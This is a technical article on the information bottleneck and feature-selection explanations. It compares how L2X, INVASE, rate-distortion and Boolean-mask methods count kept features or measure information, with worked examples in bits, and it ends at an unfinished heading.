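# The information bottleneck and sparse feature masks: when counting kept features can replace measuring information

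## Mutual information, feature masks and the information bottleneck

A feature-selection explanation accounts for a prediction by identifying a small part of the input that is enough to make it, such as a few pixels of an image, a few sentences of a document or a few readings from a medical chart. The information bottleneck, a 1999 method from information theory, provides a theory for such explanations. It scores a summary of the input by how much it reveals about the thing to predict and how much it reveals about the input as a whole. A good summary reveals a lot about the thing to predict and little about the input as a whole. In practice, it is hard to measure how much a summary reveals about the input, and most people who build these explanations count the kept features instead.

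In *SMILE*, Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026) built a diagnostic network that works this way. One of their datasets holds lung scans and 81 clinical measurements for each of 751 COVID-19 patients, and the network predicts whether the illness will be severe or mild. For each patient, it keeps 20 of the 81 measurements and 30 patches of the scan, and sets the rest to zero before making the prediction. A doctor who asks why the network expects a severe course gets a list of 20 measurements. The list is short, but how much information it carries depends on how the measurements are related. If the other 61 can be worked out from these 20, the list carries as much information as all 81, but if the 20 all rise and fall together, it carries little more than a single measurement would.

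Much current work treats keeping few features as keeping little information. *ASSS* (2026), a method for shrinking datasets, states the bottleneck objective and then approximates its compression term by the expected share of items selected. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) goes further and treats sparsity as the purpose of the compression term. Yang and colleagues instead treat feature count and information as distinct and penalize each separately. Deciding between these views requires some definitions.

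X is the input, a vector of d features, and Y is the target to predict. Y can be the true label, as it is for Yang and colleagues, or the output of a trained model to be explained. The definitions hold for both, and the worked examples below use the true label. A mask M marks the features to keep, and Z is the masked input, which is all the predictor receives.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

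The entropy of a discrete variable A is the average number of bits needed to state its value:

H(A) = Σ p(a) log₂ (1/p(a))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The outcome in the COVID-19 data has an entropy of 0.84 bits, since 202 cases were severe and 549 were mild.

Conditional entropy, H(A|B), is the average number of bits still needed to state A once B is known. If half of all patients fall severely ill, and a blood test is right 90% of the time both for those who do and for those who don't, stating the outcome takes 1 bit before the test and an average of 0.47 bits after it.

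The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same values:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log₂ (p(a)/q(a))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q is the average number of extra bits needed to describe draws from p with a code designed for q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. If a positive blood test moves the odds of severe illness from 50:50 to 90:10, the divergence of the new odds from the old ones is 0.53 bits. The order of p and q matters, and swapping them here gives 0.74 bits.

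Mutual information is the number of bits, on average, that knowing one variable saves in describing the other:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

For the blood test, that is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This equals the divergence above because mutual information is also the divergence of p(a|b) from p(a), averaged over the values of b, and here both test results give the same divergence. Unlike the divergence, mutual information is symmetric, so the test and the outcome each provide the same amount of information about the other.

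Much of what follows relies on the data processing inequality. If Z is produced from X alone, then Z cannot carry more information about Y than X does, or more about Y than it carries about X.

Most clinical measurements are continuous, so their entropy needs a different definition. Differential entropy, h(A), replaces the probabilities and sum in ordinary entropy with a density and an integral. It is not the number of bits needed to send a value, since it can be negative and depends on the units. A variable spread evenly over an interval half a unit wide has a differential entropy of −1 bit, and a length has about 10 bits more in millimetres than in metres, because log₂ 1000 is about 10. If A is rounded to steps of width Δ, the rounded value has an ordinary entropy of roughly h(A) + log₂(1/Δ), which grows by one bit each time Δ halves.

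Unlike differential entropy, mutual information does not depend on the units of measurement. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Differential entropy* gives it as h(A) + h(B) − h(A,B), provided all three terms are finite. Changing the units of A adds the same amount to h(A) and h(A,B), so the change cancels. The finiteness condition matters for masks because a continuous reading that passes through unaltered has infinite mutual information with the original.

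### The objective and its curve

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, started from lossy compression. The standard theory tells an engineer how few bits suffice for a given level of distortion, but the engineer has to supply the measure of distortion, and for something like speech nobody knows the right one. Picking one arbitrarily amounts to picking the relevant features arbitrarily. Their way out was a second variable. If a transcript goes with the recording, then whatever in the sound bears on the transcript is relevant, and the rest can go. They chose the encoder, the rule that turns X into Z, to

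minimise I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term, the compression term, is the number of bits needed to send Z, and it is small when Z reveals little about X. The second, the relevance term, rewards a Z that predicts Y. At β = 0 the best encoder sends every input to the same point. As β grows without limit, Z becomes arbitrarily detailed. Without the compression term the problem would be trivial, because, as Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) point out in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Z = X is already as informative about Y as anything can be.

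For variables with finitely many values, Tishby and colleagues worked out the form of the best encoder:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)))

The encoder assigns an input x to a code z with a probability that falls as the divergence between what x and z imply about Y grows. Two inputs that lead to the same prediction can therefore share a code, however different they look. Masks are a small and rather awkward subset of the encoders the theory covers, because a mask can keep or drop a blood reading but cannot merge a reading of 7.1 with one of 7.2, even when the difference never matters.

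*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) defines the trade-off between the two terms as a curve that gives, for each r, the largest I(Z;Y) any Z can reach while I(X;Z) is at most r. The curve rises and is concave, so each further bit about the input adds at most as much information about Y as the one before. Tishby and colleagues called this shape "convex". Where the curve is smooth, its slope at the solution for a given β is 1/β.

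For example, let Y be Gaussian and let X be Y plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance. X then carries half a bit of information about Y. By a formula in Park, Fahs and Assaad (2026), *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, the best encoder with a budget of 1 bit captures 0.34 bits of relevance, and the best with 2 bits captures 0.46. Increasing the budget further can add only about 0.04 bits in total.

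Dividing the 1999 objective by β leaves the problem unchanged and moves the weight to the other term. Renaming 1/β as β gives

minimise −I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z)

and this is the form from here on. A large β now means strong compression, the reverse of its meaning in 1999. The literature uses both conventions, sometimes in the same paper. Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, put β on relevance when they state the objective and on compression in the very next equation. Anyone who copies a value of β from a paper should check which side it was on.

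This form is preferable because β takes the place of a sparsity weight. Feature selection usually minimises a prediction loss plus λ times the number of kept features, while the bottleneck minimises a prediction term plus β times the information kept. β is the number of bits about Y that one bit about X must provide to be worth keeping. By the data processing inequality, a bit about X never provides more than one bit about Y, so keeping nothing is an optimal solution when β is 1 or above. In the Gaussian example, keeping nothing is already optimal at β = 0.5, the initial slope of the curve.

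A trained model usually gives one definite class for each input, so Y is a function of X. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that the curve then consists of two straight pieces. It rises with I(Z;Y) equal to I(X;Z) until it reaches H(Y), and then it is flat. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 selects the same corner, where Z is just a copy of Y, so varying β does not trace the trade-off. A little noise in the labels hardly helps, because all the solutions stay close to the corner. The theorem covers unrestricted encoders, and a mask usually cannot output a bare copy of Y, so a family of masks may still respond to β. If sweeping β on a deterministic classifier gives the same explanation every time, the cause may be the shape of the curve rather than a bug in the code.

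When the mask is a deterministic function of X, X determines Z, so the compression term I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the masked input, H(Z). Yang and colleagues use this identity to argue that penalizing entropy differs from counting features, and they illustrate it with a drawing of four features. Two pairs of features separate the classes equally well, but the points of one pair lie closer together. A count of features doesn't distinguish the pairs, whereas an entropy penalty favors the tighter one. Their conclusion is right, but the drawing is weak support for it. The points are continuous, so their tightness is measured by differential entropy, and changing the units of the axes could reverse the choice. Binary features avoid this problem. Two independent binary features, each split 50:50, carry 2 bits, while two copies of one such feature carry only 1 bit, even though the count is two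 in both cases.

### Two bounds that a network can optimise

Neither term of the objective is easy to compute. In 2016, Alemi and colleagues knew of two exceptions: when the variables are all discrete and when they are jointly Gaussian. Images fit neither case, so the team replaced each term with a bound that a neural network can optimise.

Take relevance first. I(Z;Y) equals H(Y) − H(Y|Z), and the difficult part is H(Y|Z), which depends on the true distribution p(y|z). Finding that would mean averaging over every input that could have produced z. So put a predictor q(y|z) in its place, an ordinary network with its own parameters. Its cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, splits into two parts:

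E[−log q(Y|Z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[D(p(y|Z)‖q(y|Z))]

The divergence cannot be negative, so the cross-entropy is never below H(Y|Z), and therefore

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log q(Y|Z)]

H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. The gap between the two sides of the bound measures how far the predictor falls short of the best prediction possible from Z. In the blood test example, if the predictor gives odds of 70:30 when the true odds are 90:10, its cross-entropy is 0.64 bits. The bound then puts the test's relevance at 0.36 bits, while the true value is 0.53. The missing 0.17 bits are due to the predictor's error, and further training can recover them.

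The compression term starts from the other form of mutual information, as an average divergence:

I(X;Z) = E[D(p(z|X)‖p(z))]

The encoder supplies p(z|x). The trouble is p(z), the distribution of Z over all inputs together. Alemi and colleagues put a fixed distribution r(z), the prior, in its place. That adds exactly one more divergence:

E[D(p(z|X)‖r(z))] = I(X;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)) ≥ I(X;Z)

Suppose Z is a single yes-or-no reading that is positive for half the patients and is passed on exactly. Z then carries 1 bit about X. With a prior of 90:10, the bound is 1.74 bits, and the excess of 0.74 bits is the divergence between 50:50 and 90:10. A badly chosen prior therefore makes the bound overstate how much information Z carries about the input.

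The two bounds point in opposite directions, and they have to. Training should raise relevance, so it needs a quantity that lies below relevance and pushes it up from there. It should lower the compression term, so it needs one that lies above. Put together, they give a loss that, apart from the constant H(Y), is never less than the true objective:

E[−log q(Y|Z)] + β E[D(p(z|X)‖r(z))]

Minimising a lower bound on I(X;Z) would be useless, because the optimiser could drive the bound to zero while Z still contained all the information in X.

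Alemi and colleagues tried this loss on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a Z of 256 noisy numbers and a standard Gaussian as the prior. At β = 0.001 the network misread 1.13% of the test digits, against 1.38% for an ordinary network. The error rose sharply once β passed about 0.01. By their account, Z then held less than the log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came when the upper bound on the information in Z was roughly 10 to 100 bits, well above 3.3, though the true figure may be lower. Their Z also doesn't work as an explanation, because 256 abstract numbers mean nothing to a reader. For Z to be meaningful to a reader, it has to consist of pieces of the input, which the mask selects.

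### Global, instance-wise, hard and soft masks

The masked input is Z = M ⊙ X, where ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Masks differ in two ways that matter for what follows.

A global mask keeps the same features for every input, so the positions of the kept features reveal nothing about any particular input. A hospital that wants to stop ordering 61 of its 81 tests needs a global mask. An instance-wise mask can change from input to input, because a network called the selector takes x and picks which of its features to keep. Yang and colleagues use instance-wise masks, so the twenty readings kept can differ from patient to patient. Because the positions in an instance-wise mask depend on x, they carry information of their own, possibly including the answer.

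The entries of a hard mask are 0 or 1, while those of a soft mask can lie anywhere between. Hard masks are easier to read as explanations, because each sentence is either in or out, but soft masks are easier to train, because a jump from 0 to 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Most methods therefore use both. The selector of Paranjape and colleagues assigns each sentence of a document a probability of being kept. During training, it adds random noise to the logarithm of that probability, divides by a temperature and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At low temperatures, most entries land near 0 or 1. Paranjape and colleagues found the main alternative, which samples hard masks and learns from the resulting scores, quite unstable. At test time, the method adds no noise and keeps a fixed share of the sentences, those with the highest probabilities. If human annotators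 mark about a tenth of a text as evidence, a tenth is a sensible share. Yang and colleagues instead fix the number of features to keep, k. They draw k soft selections, each concentrated on one feature, and take the largest value at each position, which leaves about k features with high values.

The entries of a soft mask do not measure amounts of information. Multiplying a blood reading by 0.01 only changes its units, and mutual information does not depend on units. A fixed mask with 0.01 in all 81 places has entries that sum to 0.81, so a penalty on that sum would make it seem sparser than a hard mask that keeps a single feature. But the soft mask discards no information, because a predictor can recover the whole chart by multiplying by 100.

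## Writing a feature-selection explanation as an information bottleneck

With the masked input in the place of Z, the objective reads

minimise −I(M ⊙ X; Y) + β I(X; M ⊙ X)

and the search runs over rules for producing the mask. Four decisions remain before anyone can train such a thing: what Y is, whether the mask may change from input to input, whether the predictor can see which positions are empty, and what fills them. Two teams can write down the same formula, decide differently, and end up with explanations that mean different things.

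### The target and the reach of the mask

The mask picks out features that carry evidence about the outcome if Y is the true label, and features that predict the model's answer if Y is the output of a trained model. Suppose a model for lung scans relies on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of the image. With the label as Y, the mask can leave out the mark and select lung tissue instead, which hides the model's fault. With the output as Y, the mark is worth keeping because it helps predict the model's answer. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, call the setting with the true label in-situ and the setting with the model's output post-hoc.

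Even in the post-hoc setting, the mask may not show which features the model uses. Suppose two measurements are exact copies of each other and the model uses only the first. A mask that keeps the second instead has just as much relevance, because the output can be predicted equally well from either. The two masks can't be distinguished by training a new predictor to imitate the model, but they can be by running the original model on the masked input, provided the removed values are filled in a suitable way.

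The second decision is whether to use a global or an instance-wise mask. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a café. Below 20°C, its profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate. At 20°C and above, it depends on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. A global mask has to keep all four sales figures and the temperature. An instance-wise mask keeps three features on a cold day and four on a warm one, including the temperature. The owner can use the global mask to decide what to record and the instance-wise mask to explain a particular day's profit.

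A mask can also be shared by some of the inputs in a dataset. *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities* (Heiß, Levie and colleagues, 2020) studies a network that recognises instruments from recordings, and optimises one mask for all the recordings of each instrument. The mask has two entries, one for the strength of the frequencies and one for their phase. For guitars the entries were 0.0 and 0.999, and for strings they were 1.0 and 0.0. A single mask for the whole dataset would have had to keep both strength and phase, and would not have shown this difference.

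### Empty positions

Some methods give the predictor an explicit marker for each dropped position. Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, pass on each kept pixel as its value and a 1, and each dropped pixel as two zeros. Other methods only replace the dropped values with zeros, but a continuous reading is almost never exactly zero, so the zeros still show which positions were dropped.

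With an instance-wise mask, the pattern of kept positions contributes to I(Z;Y) along with the kept values, so the score may overstate how much the values explain. In the extreme case, called leakage, the pattern alone is enough to predict Y. Ellinson and colleagues make the pattern hard to detect by replacing each dropped value with a random draw from that feature's distribution, so that it looks like an ordinary one.

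The constant that replaces dropped features can also affect how well a network performs. In theory, it should make no difference if the predictor trains on masked inputs and knows which positions were masked, because information does not depend on the symbol that carries it. Senetaire and colleagues tested constants from −10 to 9 on data with eleven standard Gaussian features, five of which determined the label for any one input, and trained selectors to keep five. Both the accuracy and the choice of features got much worse when the constant was outside the range from −1 to 1.

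If the model itself has to process the filled input, the explanation also depends on how the absent features are filled in. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish three meanings of an absent feature: a fixed reference value, a value drawn without regard to the kept features, or a value drawn from its distribution given the kept features. The last two agree only when the features are independent.

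The two ways of drawing a removed feature give opposite results when one measurement is a copy of the other. If the mask keeps the second copy and the first is drawn independently of it, the model's output changes and the mask fails. If the first is instead drawn from its distribution conditional on the second, its original value is recovered exactly and the mask passes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) favours the conditional draw. It argues that this is the only way of removing features consistent with the axioms of probability, and proves that it gives explanations of this type an information-theoretic meaning.

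Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) avoid the conditional draw in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, because a fill-in network might always paint a car near a traffic light. If the mask then drops the car, nobody can tell whether the car was unimportant or just easy to restore. They use a simpler random fill, but this produces images unlike any the model was trained on, and Heiß and colleagues point out that the model's outputs on such images may be poor evidence of its normal behaviour. The conditional draw is right for a bottleneck, which is about what the kept features reveal, but wrong for finding out which of two copies of a feature a model uses.

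### L2X and INVASE: a budget and a price

L2X, short for "learning to explain", is the method of Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*. Y is the output of the model under study, the mask is instance-wise, and the user fixes the number of features k in advance. The objective is

maximise I(X_S; Y) subject to |S| = k

where S is the set of kept features and X_S their values. Chen and colleagues replace the relevance term with the same kind of lower bound that Alemi and colleagues used. In practice the selector and a new predictor train together to minimise

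E[−Σ p_m(y|X) log q(y|Z)]

where the sum runs over the classes, p_m is the model's own probability for each class and q is the predictor's. Dropped entries become zero. The selector scores every feature and, during training, draws soft masks by the scheme that Yang and colleagues later used. At test time it keeps the k features with the highest scores. That takes one pass through the selector, whereas LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around each input, needs thousands of evaluations of the original model.

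L2X has no compression term. Its constraint treats all sets of k features alike, so k copies of one reading count the same as k unrelated readings. The copies will usually score lower on relevance, but the objective doesn't reward them for carrying less information. The limit k is also the same for every input, so in the café, k = 3 would suit a cold day but leave out a relevant feature on a warm one.

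INVASE, by Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, lets the number vary. Here Y is the label. The ideal is the smallest set of features that leaves the distribution of Y exactly as the whole input would. Since exact equality is too strict to train for, the objective puts a price on departures from it, which *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) states for a single input as

minimise D(p(Y|x)‖p(Y|x_S)) + λ|S|

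The first term looks different from relevance, but on average it is the same thing. Averaged over inputs, the divergence splits into the cross-entropy of the best prediction from Z, minus a part that does not depend on the mask:

E[D(p(Y|X)‖p(Y|Z))] = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y)

Here Z stands for everything the predictor receives, including any positions it can see. I(X;Y) is a property of the data, so up to a constant INVASE solves

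minimise −I(Z;Y) + λ E|S|

INVASE keeps the bottleneck's relevance term but replaces β times I(X;Z) with λ times the number of selected features. L2X uses the same relevance term but sets a fixed limit on that number instead of penalizing it.

INVASE trains three networks: a selector, a predictor and a baseline. The selector gives each feature a probability and samples a hard mask from these probabilities. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (Zhong and Zhang, 2021) describes a predictor that receives the mask and the kept values, and a baseline that receives the whole input. The selector's reward depends on how the predictor's loss compares with the baseline's, minus a penalty of λ for each kept feature. The baseline steadies training without changing the optimum. No gradient passes through the sampling step, so the selector learns from the rewards for the masks it samples, which Ellinson and colleagues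 describe as slow. Senetaire and colleagues add that a good λ is hard to find.

*Hide&Seek* keeps the price and does away with the draw. Its loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times the average mask entry, and each feature reaches the predictor as a blend:

z = m x + (1 − m) x̂

with x̂ a random draw from the feature's own distribution. Unlike plain multiplication, blending destroys information, because the predictor cannot subtract noise it has never seen. If a reading is Gaussian, an entry of 0.5 leaves half a bit of information about it. The penalty still adds up mask entries and not bits, so Ellinson and colleagues are also counting.

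### Rate-distortion explanations

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, took their terms from the theory of lossy compression, where the rate is the number of bits sent and the distortion is the error in what arrives. They start from one input x and a finished classifier Φ, whose score lies between 0 and 1. Keep the features in S, replace the others with random values, and call the result y. The distortion is the expected change in the score:

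D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²]

The rate is the number of kept features, and the explanation is the smallest set that holds the distortion to ε or less:

R(ε) = min |S| subject to D(S) ≤ ε

Here, "rate" is defined as a count of kept features. In compression theory, the rate is a mutual information, which is an average over many inputs, but a mask found for a single x involves only one input. Macdonald and colleagues also measure distortion differently from the bottleneck, using the squared change in the score instead of the divergence between two predictions. This difference may matter little in practice, because the explanations hardly changed when Kolek and colleagues replaced the squared difference with a divergence.

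Finding the smallest set is very hard. Macdonald and colleagues proved that, in the worst case and unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set much closer to the smallest than the one that keeps everything. The proof concerns classifiers built as logic circuits, which ordinary neural networks of moderate size can imitate. So they switched to soft masks, with each feature a blend of its true value and noise, and minimised

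D(s) + λ Σ sᵢ

by gradient descent, separately for each input. There is no selector to train, and the original model does the predicting.

The number of features kept also depends on how the image is described. Kolek and colleagues apply the same method to an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. These coefficients describe the image as a sum of patterns of different sizes and positions. The wavelet transform is reversible, so the coefficients hold the same information as the pixels, but a large smooth area takes thousands of pixels and only a few coefficients. Penalizing the count therefore gives scattered dots when the features are pixels, and smooth patches with clean edges when they are wavelet coefficients.

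### A compression term on Boolean masks

Zhmoginov and colleagues are the only ones of the four to keep both terms. Their Y is the label of an image, and their objective is the bottleneck with the masked image as Z:

minimise β I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y)

Their masks are hard, or Boolean, so that the value of a dropped pixel cannot get through. The selector gives every pixel a probability of being kept and then tosses a separate coin for each. Because the tosses are random, the compression term has two parts:

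I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

The second part is easy to compute because, once the image is known, only the tosses are uncertain, and their entropies add up. The first part depends on the distribution of all masked images. Zhmoginov and colleagues bound it by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the masked image into a small noisy code and then rebuilds it. The network's loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe the masked image. This is the bound of Alemi and colleagues with a learned prior in place of a fixed one.

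Such a term weights pixels unequally. Plain background is easy to reconstruct, so it adds little to the term however many pixels it covers, while a small patch of texture can add a lot. In one test, Zhmoginov and colleagues put two or four handwritten digits in each picture and labeled the picture by its smallest digit. The masks nearly always blocked everything except the area around that digit, and accuracy in most runs reached about 95% with two digits and 90% with four.

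The term was also hard to tune, because the mask opened completely when β was too small and closed completely when β was large enough. Zhmoginov and colleagues got usable masks by adjusting β during training to keep the autoencoder's loss in a chosen range, or by removing the loss's influence once it was low enough. Both methods set a limit, as k does in L2X, but on description length instead of the number of features. On photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits, tight limits often produced masks of alternating open and closed stripes. The stripes kept the autoencoder's loss low and still let the classifier count, but they are a poor guide to where the digits are, so a mask that carries little information can still be hard for a person to interpret.

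| Method | Target Y | What limits the mask | Compression term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Model's output | Exactly k features | No, a fixed count |
| INVASE | Label | λ for each kept feature | No, a price on the count |
| Rate-distortion explanation | Model's output | Fewest features within ε, or λ times the sum of mask entries | No, a count under the name of rate |
| Zhmoginov and colleagues | Label | β times a bound on I(X;Z) | Yes |

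### Four fair bits

We can see how the objectives behave in an example small enough to solve by hand. X consists of four independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when X1 and X2 are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Y does not depend on X3 or X4. We start with a global mask.

Y is 1 for a quarter of the inputs, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits. Suppose the mask keeps only X1. Half the time, X1 is 0 and Y must be 0. The other half, X1 is 1 and Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so X1 has a relevance of 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, X2 has the same relevance. Keeping both X1 and X2 determines Y and gives the full 0.811 bits. Keeping X3 or X4 adds no relevance.

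The bits are fair and independent, so for a mask that keeps k of them, the compression term I(X;Z) is exactly k bits. The number of kept features therefore equals the information, so with λ = β the INVASE objective and the bottleneck objective are the same apart from a constant. The count and the information can differ when features are dependent or not uniformly distributed.

| Kept | Relevance (bits) | Compression (bits) | Cost at β = 0.3 | Cost at β = 0.45 |
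|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 | 0.311 | 1 | −0.011 | 0.139 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.811 | 2 | −0.211 | 0.089 |
| X1 and X3 | 0.311 | 2 | 0.289 | 0.589 |
| All four | 0.811 | 4 | 0.389 | 0.989 |

The best mask is the one with the lowest objective value. Keeping both relevant bits gives 2β − 0.811, keeping one gives β − 0.311, and keeping none gives 0. Keeping both is therefore better than keeping none when β is below about 0.406. Keeping one is better than keeping none only when β is below 0.311, and better than keeping both only when β is above 0.5. No β meets both conditions, so as β increases, the best mask goes directly from two bits to none at about 0.406.

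This is because the second bit adds 0.5 bits of information, while the first adds only 0.311. For β between 0.311 and 0.406, a search that adds one feature at a time wrongly stops before trying the second bit, because the first bit alone adds less information than its penalty β. Features that work as a pair always cause this problem. In an extreme case, one of the test sets that Chen and colleagues used, the label depends on the product of two features, and neither is useful alone.

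With a budget of k = 1, by contrast, a global mask keeps X1 or X2, whichever comes first, and gives 0.311 bits of relevance. This is a valid choice of best single feature, but another scheme gets more relevance from the same number of bits. Tossing a coin for each input, then showing both X1 and X2 on heads and neither on tails, also uses one bit on average and gives 0.406 bits of relevance.

An encoder not restricted to masks would do better than either. It could send Y, which carries 0.811 bits about each of X and Y, and doing so is worthwhile for every β below 1. For β between 0.406 and 1, this encoder would keep all the relevant information while the mask would keep none, because a mask can only send Y along with 1.189 bits of other information.

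Most software computes cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so anyone checking these figures in code will find the switch at a penalty of about 0.281 nats per feature instead of 0.406 bits.

An instance-wise mask changes the threshold. Suppose the mask always keeps X1 but keeps X2 only when X1 is 1, because the output is already determined when X1 is 0. The predictor still gets all 0.811 bits, and the presence or absence of X2 adds no information beyond X1. The mask now keeps 1.5 bits on average, so it is worth using up to a β of about 0.541.

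For a rate-distortion explanation, suppose Φ is the same rule, fair coin flips replace the dropped bits, and X1 and X2 are both 1. The distortion is 0.375 with neither bit kept, 0.25 with one kept and 0 with both. If each kept bit adds a penalty λ, minimizing the total keeps both bits when λ is below 0.1875 and neither when it is above, so again no value of λ selects exactly one, though a distortion limit of 0.25 does. If instead X1 is 0 and X2 is 1, keeping only X1 reduces the distortion to 0. Keeping only X2 gives 0.25, which is worse than the 0.125 from keeping neither, because fixing X2 at 1 makes an output of 1 more likely when the correct output is 0.

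If removed features are set to 0 instead of by coin flips, every input with an output of 0 gets an empty explanation, because the model already outputs 0 when every feature is removed. A user would then see no features listed as the reason for three quarters of the model's answers.

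## Why the compression term is hard to measure

In the example of four fair bits, the compression term was the number of bits kept. It is harder to measure for continuous inputs such as blood readings and scans, because I(X;Z) can be infinite, and then no amount of data will help. Adding noise or rounding the values makes it finite, but it may still be too large to estimate accurately from any realistic number of samples.

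### Exact copies carry infinite information

Suppose a mask keeps a single reading, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and passes it on exactly. Each decimal place of the reading carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the decimal places never end, so I(X;Z) is infinite. It is also infinite when the mask keeps all 81 readings, so the compression term cannot be used to compare the two masks. Relevance can never exceed H(Y), which is 0.84 bits in the COVID-19 data, so for any β above zero, the best mask keeps nothing.

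Passing the readings through a neural network rarely changes this. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) studied networks with no randomness whose input has a continuous density over at least part of its range. They proved that each hidden layer carries infinite information about the input for almost every choice of weights if the activation function is a leaky ReLU or is smooth and strictly increasing, like the sigmoid. The result can fail for an ordinary ReLU, which turns every negative number into 0 and so can reduce a continuous input to a few separate values. Amjad and Geiger argue that the bottleneck objective, which earlier work had described as hard to compute, is infinite in this case, so an estimate from data reflects the estimator and the data set more than the information.

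Making the mask random does not solve the problem if the mask is still hard, meaning that it multiplies each feature by 0 or 1. Dropout, a training technique, does the same to the outputs of a network's units, switching them off at random. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, studied it in the setting of Amjad and Geiger's theorem. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that I(X;Z) stays infinite when each unit gets its own independent coin toss, because all the tosses sometimes come up 1, and that pattern alone passes on infinite information. Theorem 3.2 shows that for every other way of drawing zeros and ones, I(X;Z) is either infinite or zero, and it is zero only if the patterns almost surely block all information. Adilova and colleagues call any finite estimate for such a network "infinitely wrong".

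A short argument gives the same result for a mask applied directly to the input. If the predictor receives both the pattern of kept positions and the kept values, together they carry infinite information as soon as the mask sometimes keeps a continuous reading. With 81 features, the pattern has at most 81 bits of entropy, so hiding it removes at most 81 bits, and the remaining information is still infinite. Even a mask that keeps one continuous reading for one patient in a million, and nothing for anyone else, has an infinite compression term.

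Adilova and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that, under certain conditions, I(X;Z) is finite when each output is multiplied by a random factor from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian with mean 1. The input must be bounded, and the activation functions must have limited steepness. The random factors must be independent of one another given the input, and must have bounded differential entropy and a bounded mean square. The average logarithm of the size of the nonzero outputs must also be finite. This last condition fails only when outputs are concentrated extremely close to zero, and Adilova and colleagues consider their own example of such a failure unrealistic.

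The number of bits depends on the amount of noise. Adding Gaussian noise to a Gaussian reading leaves 3.3 bits about the original if the noise's standard deviation is a tenth of the reading's, and 6.6 bits if it is a hundredth. Explanation methods that add noise on purpose therefore measure information relative to a noise level that a person or training procedure has to choose.

### Bins and finite data sets

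The standard way to get a finite number without noise is to sort the values into bins and compute the entropy of the binned values. The result depends on the bin width, and so can the choice between two masks. Suppose one mask keeps a reading spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another keeps three independent yes-or-no tests, each positive for half the patients. The tests carry 3 bits. With bins a quarter of a unit wide, the reading carries 2 bits and looks more compressed than the tests. With bins a tenth of a unit wide, it carries 3.3 bits and looks less compressed. Using the computer's numerical precision as the bin width doesn't avoid the problem, because storing the readings in a longer number format would raise the compression term.

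Binning can give misleading estimates even when the true value is finite. Adilova and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image classifier, with Gaussian dropout and estimated I(X;Z) in two ways. The estimate based on the known noise distribution clearly showed a layer losing information about the input during training, but the binned estimate did not.

Researchers who use bins usually treat the data set as the whole distribution, with each of its N examples equally likely. X then has an entropy of log₂ N, which is about 15.9 bits for 60,000 examples. Two examples almost never have exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so with fine enough bins a single kept feature identifies the example, and the compression term is 15.9 bits. Keeping more features adds no information about which example it is, so the term stays at 15.9 bits whether the mask keeps one feature or a thousand.

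For the 751 COVID-19 patients, the compression term can be at most 9.6 bits. A mask that keeps one continuous reading already reaches that maximum, so keeping the other 80 adds nothing to the term. Under the true continuous distribution, the penalty for keeping even one reading outweighs any benefit. In both cases, β doesn't help anyone choose between 5 features and 50. Gradient descent fails too because, as Amjad and Geiger point out, the term changes only when two examples with different codes come to share one, or the other way round, and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

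Treating the data set as the distribution also distorts relevance. If a reading identifies a patient in the data set, it determines that patient's recorded outcome, so even a random serial number would appear to provide the full 0.84 bits. Testing the predictor on new patients reveals the error.

Amjad and Geiger conclude that networks trained successfully with the bottleneck succeed because of added noise, a built-in decision rule or a replacement objective, not because of the bottleneck principle itself. They suggest that penalties designed directly for the desired properties may work better. A count of kept features is one such penalty. They advise anyone who uses bins to choose them partly to favour those properties, since trying to estimate the compression term's true value is bound to fail.

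### What a sample can certify

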